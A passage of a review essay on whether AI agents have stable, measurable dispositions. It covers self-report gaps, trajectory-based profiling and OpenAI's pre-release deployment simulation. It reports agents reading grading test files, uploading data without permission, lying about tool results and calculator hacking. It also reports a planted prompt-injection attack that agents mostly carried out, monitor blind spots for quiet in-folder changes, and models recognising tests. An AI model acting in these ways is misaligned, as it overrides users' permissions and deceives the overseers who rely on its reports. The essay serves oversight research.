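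Another objection is that human inventories ask about traits, such as extraversion, that a model may not have. The model may still be able to report how often it refuses requests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five stable groups: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities.

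The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings capped the possible correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78, so it can't explain a figure this low. Of the five traits, people rated guardedness the most reliably, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even this could be chance, and self-reported verbosity didn't predict how many words a model wrote.

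Contreras also had three AI models rate the replies. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts and engages, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. A company that checked its questionnaire only against an AI judge could therefore conclude that it worked. The study used just 20 prompts, and people rated only 300 of the replies, so a broader sample might show somewhat more agreement. Still, the study rules out the easiest way to explain away the earlier failures.

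### Google's situational judgement tests

If the problem is that questionnaires rely on self-description, a researcher can keep a questionnaire's content and change the task. Google researchers did this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), using situational judgement tests, which describe a realistic dilemma with two possible courses of action. Employers and psychologists already use such tests on people.

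The team started with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that made no sense as advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", and rewrote the remaining 155 as tendencies in giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people put themselves in the other person's shoes. A language model turned each statement into 16 dilemmas in which one action fits the statement and the other goes against it. Three people checked each dilemma, and 2,262 were kept. For each of these, ten other people chose the action they preferred. They came from a pool of 550 participants, according to Google's summary of the work (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026).

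In one dilemma, a user has found a trip to Iceland in a flash sale that ends in five minutes and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4, a model from xAI, recommended booking at once.

Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words and was told to commit to one action. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then matched each answer to one of the dilemma's two actions. Contreras's warning about AI judges applies less here, because matching an answer to an action is much simpler than rating how responsive it is, and the researchers found no errors in a sample of 100.

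When 80–90% of people preferred the same action, the strongest models favoured the other action in roughly 15–20% of cases, and many small models did little better than chance. When people were evenly split, on average more than 91% of a single model's answers to a dilemma favoured the same action. A model's advice is therefore highly repeatable, which makes it easier to profile. Models from different companies also tended to agree with one another, which leaves fewer differences for a profile to capture, but according to Google's summary, even leading models differed considerably in how strongly they favoured a given trait.

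Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the models how strongly they agreed with the original recommendations. They compared the replies with the models' advice on dilemmas that divided people, because an obvious right answer could hide a model's own leaning. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence against the self-ratings, because how often models recommend the impulsive action depends on how tempting the writers made it. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others, which is stronger evidence.

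The tests are a clear improvement on asking a model whether it is impulsive, but they measure advice in a single reply. A model that tells a user to book a trip might still ask for confirmation before spending the user's money. The instruction to commit also suppresses hedging, which may be the model's normal behaviour and which a profile should record.

### What follows for profiles built from actions

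A model may still have dispositions when a questionnaire fails to measure them, as Meyer and colleagues caution. They note that items such as "I like to go to parties" assume a life that a model doesn't have. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) offer some evidence of real differences between models. They had models rate words for qualities such as morality and pleasantness, then separated out the judgements that all models shared and each model's general tendency to rate high or low. Each model's remaining reactions to particular words explained 4.8% to 34.0% of the variation, depending on the quality, and formed consistent patterns. Whether these patterns affect anything a model does for a user is still unknown.

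Models' self-reports often don't match their behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found an average correlation of just 0.11 between agents' recorded behaviour and their Big Five scores, and in *AgentHabit* the models' self-descriptions matched their usual behaviour on only about half of its measures. If anything, this gap is a reason to build profiles from agents' actions, since those profiles don't use self-reports.

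Response bias is a more serious worry, because actions can also depend on the format of a task. Suppose a trading agent tends to buy whatever is near the top of a list. If the prompt lists companies alphabetically, Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple come early, and the agent will appear to prefer technology shares. A researcher can shuffle the list to check whether the preference remains, which serves the same purpose as a reversed item in a questionnaire. Records of ordinary use rarely include such a control, so anyone who builds a profile from them has to check that a tendency persists when the tasks and the harness change.

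## Do agents' recorded actions reveal stable traits?

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues used a method they call A-B-D (for "agent behavioral data") to look for stable traits in existing records of agents' actions. They gathered 345,667 trajectories from 21 public sources, covering work such as repairing software, browsing the web and dealing with customers. They then labelled what the agents did at each step, subtracted the influence of the task and the harness, discarded every measure that failed a test of stability, and summarised the rest as six traits.

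### Collecting and labelling the runs

The team excluded most of the trajectories early on. More than 63,000 came from models outside the study, such as versions trained for a single task, and about 43,000 were too short to show much behaviour. The team also excluded models that appeared in only one kind of task, because it couldn't check whether their habits carried over to another. It kept at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task and harness to limit the cost of labelling. That left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models in 50 harnesses.

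A trajectory mixes prose, code and tool output, so comparing agents requires a common vocabulary. The team used Act-ONOMY, a labelling scheme from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. That paper derives the scheme from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. It has 10 actions, such as planning, retrieving and executing, divided into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories.

The finest categories can identify quite specific behaviour. In one run, an agent repairing Django, a popular web framework, wrote that it would be prudent to test its change, noted that it couldn't run a server to do so, and submitted the change anyway. The repair failed. In a set of 32 runs, the categories' creators found the same pattern in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, and the creators say the labels need more validation before they are used for diagnosis.

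For A-B-D, the language model GPT-OSS-120B labelled all 947,383 steps by picking up to three short quotes from each step and assigning each quote to an action and a subaction. The quality of these labels is a serious weakness. When the scheme's creators tested it on 20 sentences from research papers, two people agreed on the action with a kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model agreed with one of them at 0.74. On 56 steps from real trajectories, Zhao and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.30 between GPT-OSS-120B and a human. The model labelled 22 of the steps as planning and 18 as reasoning, while the human labelled 11 and 8.

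Fifty-six steps is a small sample. A labeller that makes the same mistakes with every model can still rank the models correctly, but if it mistakes a particular phrase for planning, models that use that phrase often will appear to plan more than they do. This error would be similar to response bias in a questionnaire.

### Subtracting the task and the harness

The labels yield 211 measures of how an agent works, which the researchers call functional features. They include the share of actions that are planning, how often planning follows a check of the results, and whether reasoning comes early or late in the run. Another 107 features describe the agent's wording. To compute these, the team removed code, file paths and web addresses and ran the remaining prose through LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty.

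An agent may plan a lot because its harness tells it to, or because the task is long. To separate these influences from the model's own tendency, the team fitted the following equation to each feature:

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

Here y is the feature's value in one run, μ is a baseline, α, β and γ are the amounts that the task, harness and model add, and e is the remainder. The researchers then subtracted the estimated α and β. Suppose that planning makes up 30% of the actions in a run, that this kind of task typically adds 8 percentage points, and that the harness adds 10. The adjusted figure is 12%, plus a constant that is the same for every run. The method works only if several models share a harness, so the researchers dropped any harness they had seen with just one model.

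The equation gives each harness the same effect on every model. One model followed Wang's cash rule, but another might not have. The adjusted profile therefore removes only the average effect of a model's surroundings, and a client would still have to find out how her own harness changes the model's behaviour.

### Three filters, and how much they let through

The team next tested all 318 features for stability.

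| Filter | What it is meant to exclude | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | Scores that depend on a few odd runs | 0.7 | 179 |
| Cross-task correlation | Differences between models that appear only in some tasks | 0.3 | 118 |
| Share of variance due to the model | Features on which models hardly differ | 0.10 | 79 |

To measure *split-half reliability*, the researchers randomly divided each model's runs on one kind of task into two halves and averaged the feature in each half. They then calculated the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Because each average uses only half the data, they corrected r to 2r/(1 + r). An r of 0.54 becomes about 0.70, which is just enough to pass.

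The *cross-task correlation* is a check on whether, say, the models that plan most when repairing software also plan most when serving customers. The team calculated it for every pair of tasks with at least four models in common and took the average. The last filter compares the variation between models with the variation between runs of the same model:

share = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(runs))

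These thresholds are reasonable for finding traits but very lenient for predicting a single action. A correlation of 0.3 means that the models' averages on one task account for only 9% of the differences between their averages on another. Zhao and colleagues chose this threshold because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed 0.30, so they require agents to be about as consistent as people.

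When a feature's share is 0.10, 90% of the variation that remains after the adjustment is between runs of the same model. Suppose we pick two models at random and predict that the one with the higher average will score higher when each does one more run. If the scores follow a bell curve, this prediction will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The feature that best distinguishes the models is how often they write "we", with a share of 0.49, which would raise the accuracy to about 75%. Half of the functional features that passed have a share of 0.16 or less, which gives an accuracy of about 63% or less. These figures are for features of a whole run, and any single action within the run is harder to predict.

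Averaging removes much of the variation between runs. Even when the model accounts for only 10% of the variation in a feature across single runs, it accounts for about 77% of the variation in 30-run averages, so those averages are fairly reliable.

### The six traits

Of the 79 features that passed, 31 are functional and 48 are linguistic. The researchers summarised each set with factor analysis, which looks for groups of features that rise and fall together across models. They found two factors in the functional features and four in the linguistic ones.

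| Factor | What a high score means | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
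| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks with phrases like "Great, I can see" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most others are near the average |

The trait names are broader than what the scores measure. An agent counts as "responsible" here if it writes politely and as if it were working alongside the reader. If a company published this score, as Chia wanted companies to do with traits, many people would think it described how the agent acts.

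The two functional factors are the most stable. When the team repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, both factors always reappeared in nearly the same form. The linguistic features produced four factors in only six of the twelve repetitions, and the absolutist factor was the least stable. Some traits also change quickly from one generation of models to the next. Newer models tended to have lower "responsible" scores (correlation −0.68), so a description of an agent's manner could be out of date after its next upgrade. Planfulness was the only factor positively correlated with task success (0.38).

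The factors were almost unrelated to the models' self-reports. For example, "energetic" conduct correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero with this many models. In people, matched traits and behaviours correlate at around 0.30. The self-reports may still be accurate, because "energetic" measures cheerful narration, and there's no strong reason to expect an extravert to narrate file searches. A fairer test, like Contreras's, uses self-report questions about the behaviours that researchers observe.

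### Habits on everyday tasks

*AgentHabit*, also from September 2026, provides such a test. It controls for the harness more directly by giving all 18 models the same instructions and the same four tools. Each model did 86 everyday tasks three times, with another model playing the user.

To decide what to record, three researchers and three language models read 408 trial runs and proposed 716 differences between agents, which the researchers merged into 23 "axes". Each axis has a fixed set of labels. For example, an agent that lacks some information can ask and wait, ask while giving a provisional answer, state an assumption, treat a guess as fact, or silently leave out part of the answer. A language model labelled the runs. When at least two of three human raters agreed on a label, the model matched them in 84% of cases. But all three raters agreed in only 47% of cases overall, so some labels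 are matters of judgement.

Some of the differences have practical consequences. Most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, and when a user's requirements conflict, they explain the problem and offer an alternative. Qwen's and Google's models more often leave assumptions unstated or change the request without mentioning it. A traveller without a car could book a hotel based on such an answer and find out later that the plan involves driving. Knowing who made a model doesn't always help predict these habits, since the three Claude models were slightly less alike than the average pair of models in the comparison.

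Profiles built from a tenth of the tasks identified the right model 80% of the time, and profiles built from half the tasks did so 90% of the time. A single task was enough 42% of the time, compared with less than 10% for random guessing. These results show that the habits carry over from one everyday task to another.

The self-reports came from 14 of the models, which answered a multiple-choice question about each axis ten times. They were told to describe what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant would do. A model's most frequent answer matched its own most common behaviour on 51% of the axes, compared with 33% for random answers, but it matched other models' behaviour almost as often (49%). The self-reports seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants behave in general, and very little of how the models differ from one another.

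The largest gaps between models' self-reports and their recorded actions suggest that models describe good behaviour rather than how they behave. When asked how they respond to criticism of their work, they chose "names its own mistake" in 96% of answers, but they did this in only 23% of the relevant runs. There are exceptions. For example, models reported losing track of a user's requirements much more often than they did.

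### Changing a habit

A profile is more useful if it stays the same after small changes to the agent, but a bad habit that no change can remove is a problem. *AgentHabit* tested whether habits persist by instructing two of Google's Gemma 4 models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least often on each axis. The average frequency of these behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one.

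Individual results varied widely around these averages. An instruction to decorate answers with symbols raised how often the larger model did so from 17% to 98%, while an instruction to cite sources throughout raised that behaviour only from 4% to 7%. The smaller model didn't change how it handled missing information at all. The test was demanding because it started from each model's rarest behaviour, and Wang's cash rule shows that one sentence can sometimes change a lot. A brokerage that adds an instruction therefore has to measure whether it worked.

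Further training had even less effect. The researchers trained the smaller Gemma model on runs by Claude Opus 5, the model whose profile differed most from its own. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, Gemma's similarity to Claude went from 0.604 to 0.601 with one training method and 0.607 with another, while its similarity to its original profile stayed above 0.9. The test covered only one small model and a limited set of examples, so a developer with more resources might be able to change these habits.

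### Repeating the same tool calls

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary when they repeat a task. Six models did 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits that would turn one sequence of tools into the other:

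similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sequence

If one run searches the inbox, does a calculation and writes a note, and another skips the calculation, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity across all tasks was 0.87. The *arguments* of the calls (details such as the recipient or the date) overlapped less, averaging 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", this overlap fell to 0.52.

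Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it had no clear relation to success. By contrast, agents with a steady sequence of tools succeeded 90% of the time and the others 61%. The variation may be benign in the study's tasks, where it makes no difference whether an agent looks up "Alice" or "alice". Assuming the same of a trading agent would be dangerous, because an order for 10 shares and an order for 10,000 use the same tool at the same point in the sequence and differ only in one argument.

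The six models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent agents by comparing the programs they ran, the files they used and the internet hosts they contacted. GPT-5.6 Terra did 77 tasks three times each. Repeated runs of a task had an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same resources in the same proportions, compared with 0.30 for sets that mixed in runs of a very different task. This suggests that newer agents also tend to approach a task in a recognisable way, though they vary a good deal in how they carry it out.

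### What the agent's log leaves out

For these comparisons, Bühler and colleagues ran each agent on an isolated virtual computer and recorded what it did from outside, at the level of the operating system, instead of using trajectories. A trajectory contains only one entry for each action the agent takes, even when that action starts a program that does a great many things.

In one task, an agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. Its log recorded a short program to look up seven titles as one entry, but the outside record shows that the program connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications. Those connections were harmless, but a script that sends a user's private keys to a stranger would also appear in the log as one successful command. To test such cases, the team planted instructions to run malicious scripts in the guidance files that came with some tasks. GPT-5.1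 Codex Max, an older OpenAI model, carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. The monitor caught 14 of these and raised no false alarms, but it missed every attack that made a quiet change inside the agent's own folder, where the rules allow changes.

The monitor also found odd conduct in runs that passed every test. In 16 of the 88 combinations of task and model where all three runs did so (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting irrelevant websites. In six, the agent read the test files used to grade its work. All six involved the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which suggests a real difference in propensity that an overseer would want to know about. A profile based on Act-ONOMY's ten actions could easily fail to show it, because reading a test file and reading a manual both count as retrieval.

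Logs can also lack the agent's reasoning, since some companies return it only in encrypted form. This may partly explain why almost every OpenAI model scored below average for planfulness, which A-B-D measures from plans that appear in the text. It is probably not the full explanation, because OpenAI's gpt-oss models also scored low, and their reasoning is readable.

### Recognising a model and forecasting its conduct

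These studies are good evidence that models have stable habits. But the most impressive results come from identifying which of several known models produced some behaviour, whereas an overseer usually needs to predict what a model will do. An overseer could recognise a model by its habits and still be unable to predict whether it will cause harm.

Even a trivial habit helps identify a model if it differs between models. Four of the six factors in A-B-D concern wording, as do 48 of its 79 stable features. Several of the axes in *AgentHabit* are more useful to an overseer, such as whether an agent hides that a request is impossible or claims to have checked its work without showing the check. These behaviours are common enough that a user who knows about them can take precautions. But most of the 23 axes concern working style, such as when an agent searches the web or how much it explains.

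The methods are also badly suited to detecting rare harmful acts. If a model reads a user's private files without permission once in every 1,000 runs, a profile built from 86 tasks with three runs each has only about a 23% chance of containing even one example. A-B-D has at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness, so the behaviour would be absent from nearly every average and would probably fail the first filter. A harmful act that occurs only in one type of situation could fail the second filter, which is meant to remove differences that don't carry over between tasks. If a propensity is a response to particular conditions, as Voudouris and colleagues argue, the filters will discard some of the propensities that matter most.

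A profile can even make a harmful act look like a good habit. Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent had already found the correct data on its own computer but uploaded it to a public website without permission, just to get a link it could cite. A profile would count that answer as linking to its sources, which most people would take as a sign of care.

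## Does a profile predict behaviour on new tasks and after release?

An overseer needs a profile to stay accurate in conditions where nobody has yet observed the agent. The task may be new, as when a company moves an agent from answering customers to approving refunds. Or the model may be newly released, so that it faces real users instead of the developer's tests. Researchers tried to forecast behaviour in both situations in 2026, with mixed results.

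### Propensities that can be too strong or too weak

Tests of ability usually assume that more ability never hurts. In item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, the chance of a correct answer rises steadily with a person's ability. Propensities are different, because an investor can be too timid as well as too bold. A mathematical model from 2026 allows for this by giving each question an *ideal band*, the range of a propensity that leads to the right answer. An agent whose propensity is θ succeeds with probability

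P(success) = A × σ(s(θ − L)) × σ(s(U − θ))

Here L and U are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first σ is small when the propensity is below the band, and the second is small when it is above. The slope s sets how sharply the probability drops near the limits, and A scales the result so it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Both depend on r, half the width of the band. With a base slope of 1, s = e^(1/r) and A = 1/σ(sr)². Moving one limit infinitely far away reduces the formula to the usual one for ability.

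In one question about risk, a researcher chooses between a certain $500, a certain $400 and a 75.2% chance of $515 in funding. The gamble is worth $387 on average, so the right answer is the certain $500. The scale for risk aversion runs from −3 (always picks the biggest possible prize) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (always prefers certainty). A language model judged that agents from −1 to +3 would choose correctly, so L = −1, U = 3, r = 2 and s ≈ 1.65.

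| Risk aversion θ | Probability of choosing the $500 |
|---|---|
| −3 | 4% |
| −2 | 17% |
| −1 | 54% |
| 0 | 90% |
| +1 | 100% |

The formula is less convincing at the other end of the scale. Taken literally, it gives an agent at +3 only a 54% chance of taking the larger of two certain sums, although an agent that always prefers certainty would surely take it. The figure is low because +3 is the upper limit of the band, which stops there only because the scale does.

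To measure a model's propensity, the researchers gave it about 350 such questions and found the θ that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They measured risk aversion, introversion, a habit of answering questions beyond the model's knowledge, and an artificial preference for red over blue. Without special instructions, the small Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion and the much larger Llama 3.3 scored 0.78. With those scores, Llama 3.2 has a 5% chance of answering the funding question correctly, and Llama 3.3 has a chance of over 99%. When the researchers told models to lean one way or the other, the measured propensity usually shifted in that direction, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity.

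The researchers next tested whether propensities help forecast success on different tasks. They collected 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half of the passages didn't contain the answer, and the model was supposed to say so. The researchers rated how much each question required each of 18 abilities, and which propensities it called for. A separate program then used these ratings to forecast which questions a model would get right. The program's score is how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

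For models with neutral instructions, the average score was 0.673 with abilities alone, 0.689 when the program also had the ratings for answering beyond one's knowledge, and 0.693 with all four propensities. The researchers then repeated the test on six benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind, such as law school and college entrance exams. Propensities added almost nothing to the score (0.0015) when the program had already trained on questions from the same benchmark, but when the benchmark was new to it, they added 0.019 and improved predictions for 10 of the 12 models.

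The gain of 0.019 on unfamiliar benchmarks is encouraging, but it means getting only about two more pairs right in every hundred. The program learned from a model's past results which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, and the propensity ratings described the questions. It didn't take a model's risk aversion from one task and apply it to another. So the test supports including propensities when describing tasks, but gives less evidence about whether a number like −2.79 will hold in another setting.

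### Attitudes to risk in three settings

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Six models each flew a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, decided how urgently simulated patients needed care, and divided money among three assets of differing volatility. The models did each task 100 times, so the results did not depend on a single run.

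In every trial, the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100, which helps distinguish a model that misses a danger from one that detects it and goes ahead anyway. Sun and colleagues sorted the actions into five levels, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5), and fitted a curve for the expected action at each level of perceived danger. They used the average height of the curve as the measure of the model's risk attitude, then ranked the models, with 1 as the most cautious.

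| Model | Rank with the drone | Rank with patients and with investments (the same in both) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 |

Five of the six models kept exactly the same order in all three tasks, while Grok 4 went from the boldest to the most cautious. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks after leaving Grok 4 out, which makes the rankings look more consistent than they were. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33. Even so, the agreement among the other five is very unlikely to be a fluke. If the rankings were random, the chance that some five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks is at most 1 in 2,400.

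An overseer who had tested Grok 4 on the triage and investment tasks would have seen the same result in both and expected it to fly a drone carefully. The triage task did give a warning sign. In trials with similar perceived danger, Grok 4 made its most common decision only 66% of the time, compared with at least 91% for the other models. But in the investment task Grok 4's figure was 97%, so an overseer who had tested it only there would have had no reason to worry.

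The drone task may also be a poor measure of caution. It counts moves up or down as corrections for the wind, and moves to the right as bold progress towards the goal. But the simulated wind pushes the drone left or right, so moving up or down doesn't correct for it. Grok 4's reversal could therefore partly reflect how it steers around walls.

A client can use a stable ranking to predict that GPT-5.2 will probably take more risk than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not how much either will keep in shares, which the client also needs to know. The models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the 100 people who did the same tasks, so models with neighbouring ranks may differ little in practice. The order of the models also changed from task to task when they were ranked by how sharply they become more cautious as the danger rises. This is probably the property that matters most to a client in a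 crash like the one Wang replayed.

### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI can test forecasts on a much larger scale, because it sees how people use each model after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that uses conversations with the previous model to forecast how a new one will behave:

1. Take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
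2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Have another model label each reply for the known kinds of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
5. After the release, use the same instructions to label real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

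OpenAI's method differs from the profiles discussed so far because it doesn't reduce the model to traits. It estimates how often a behaviour occurs on average across the conditions that users actually create, whereas Voudouris and colleagues would measure the rate under each set of conditions. This avoids the main difficulty in measuring a disposition, because nobody has to work out which conditions matter. However, the forecast applies only to that mix of conversations, and a rate for all users together is little help in predicting what the model will do for any one of them.

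The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or support for extremism, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

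The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, and worked out those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. It registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published comparison uses the second set.

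### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 times.

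The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others and any sensible forecast will reflect this. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while reusing the rates from GPT-5.2 as the forecast gives 0.87.

A harder test is whether the method can predict if a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual evaluation, Challenging Prompts, which consists of conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the actual rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

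This is a real advantage, though 13 cases is a small sample. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model scored perfectly, so the evaluation predicted no change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. A set of difficult conversations can show whether a model has improved on old weaknesses, but it seems a poor guide to what ordinary users will encounter.

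### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. Before seeing the results, the team predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but it didn't. Although the simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its average score was slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66).

| Occurrences per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
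|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score penalises a forecast p, when the actual share is k, by

−[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)]

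The penalty grows with k, so errors on common behaviours count for more. Three of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the table decided the result. The simulation gained a lot by correctly predicting that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it lost more than that on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Its gains and losses on the other 17 almost cancelled out. The comparison doesn't show which forecast is better in general, because the simulation would have scored better if fabricated facts had been left out.

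Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter more. It beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 others. This is a fair defence, since a forecast of no change is useless as a warning. But nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change that much, so a developer has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change, such as the simulation's forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half.

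The worst failure was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 occurrences per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate was also forecast to fall steeply from GPT-5.2, but it tripled. Yet calculator hacking is also the method's best success at finding a new behaviour. It first appeared two releases earlier, in GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search later found it in a simulation of that release.

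To find out why, the team used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the actual rates, but this one didn't for the worst categories. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as the software used to run the model, rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed the software, so the method may now be better than these results suggest.

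Some errors will remain because a model's behaviour also changes while it is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release, which probably explains part of this variation. A profile that was accurate at release could be wrong a month later, even though the model's weights are the same.

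Also, the same grader labels both the simulated and the real conversations. If it misses half the fabricated facts in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high as predicted. The comparison shows how well OpenAI can forecast its own measurements, which depend on the grader's accuracy. To detect dishonesty, the grader relies on the model's private reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model is doing.

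OpenAI now uses the method for releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and harmful responses about mental health in 0.02%, down from 0.03%. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, which is better than in the earlier study. But OpenAI couldn't check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing them. A numerical forecast is useful because people can hold the developer to it, but they can do this only if the developer keeps a working copy of the method that produced it.

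### Whether the model notices the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a forecast needs test conditions that look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues checked this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen).

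| | Real use | Simulation | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The zeros in the second row come from evaluations of ability, where the model had no reason to think about alignment. In tests designed to reveal scheming, the model mentioned an alignment test in 27% of cases. The simulation looks much more like real use than any of the conventional evaluations do, mainly because its conversations begin with messages from real users. The other tests were recognisable from their exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

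These figures may be slightly too favourable. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and a capable model might notice that it didn't write the previous replies. The study doesn't report how often this happens.

### Forecasting what agents with tools will do

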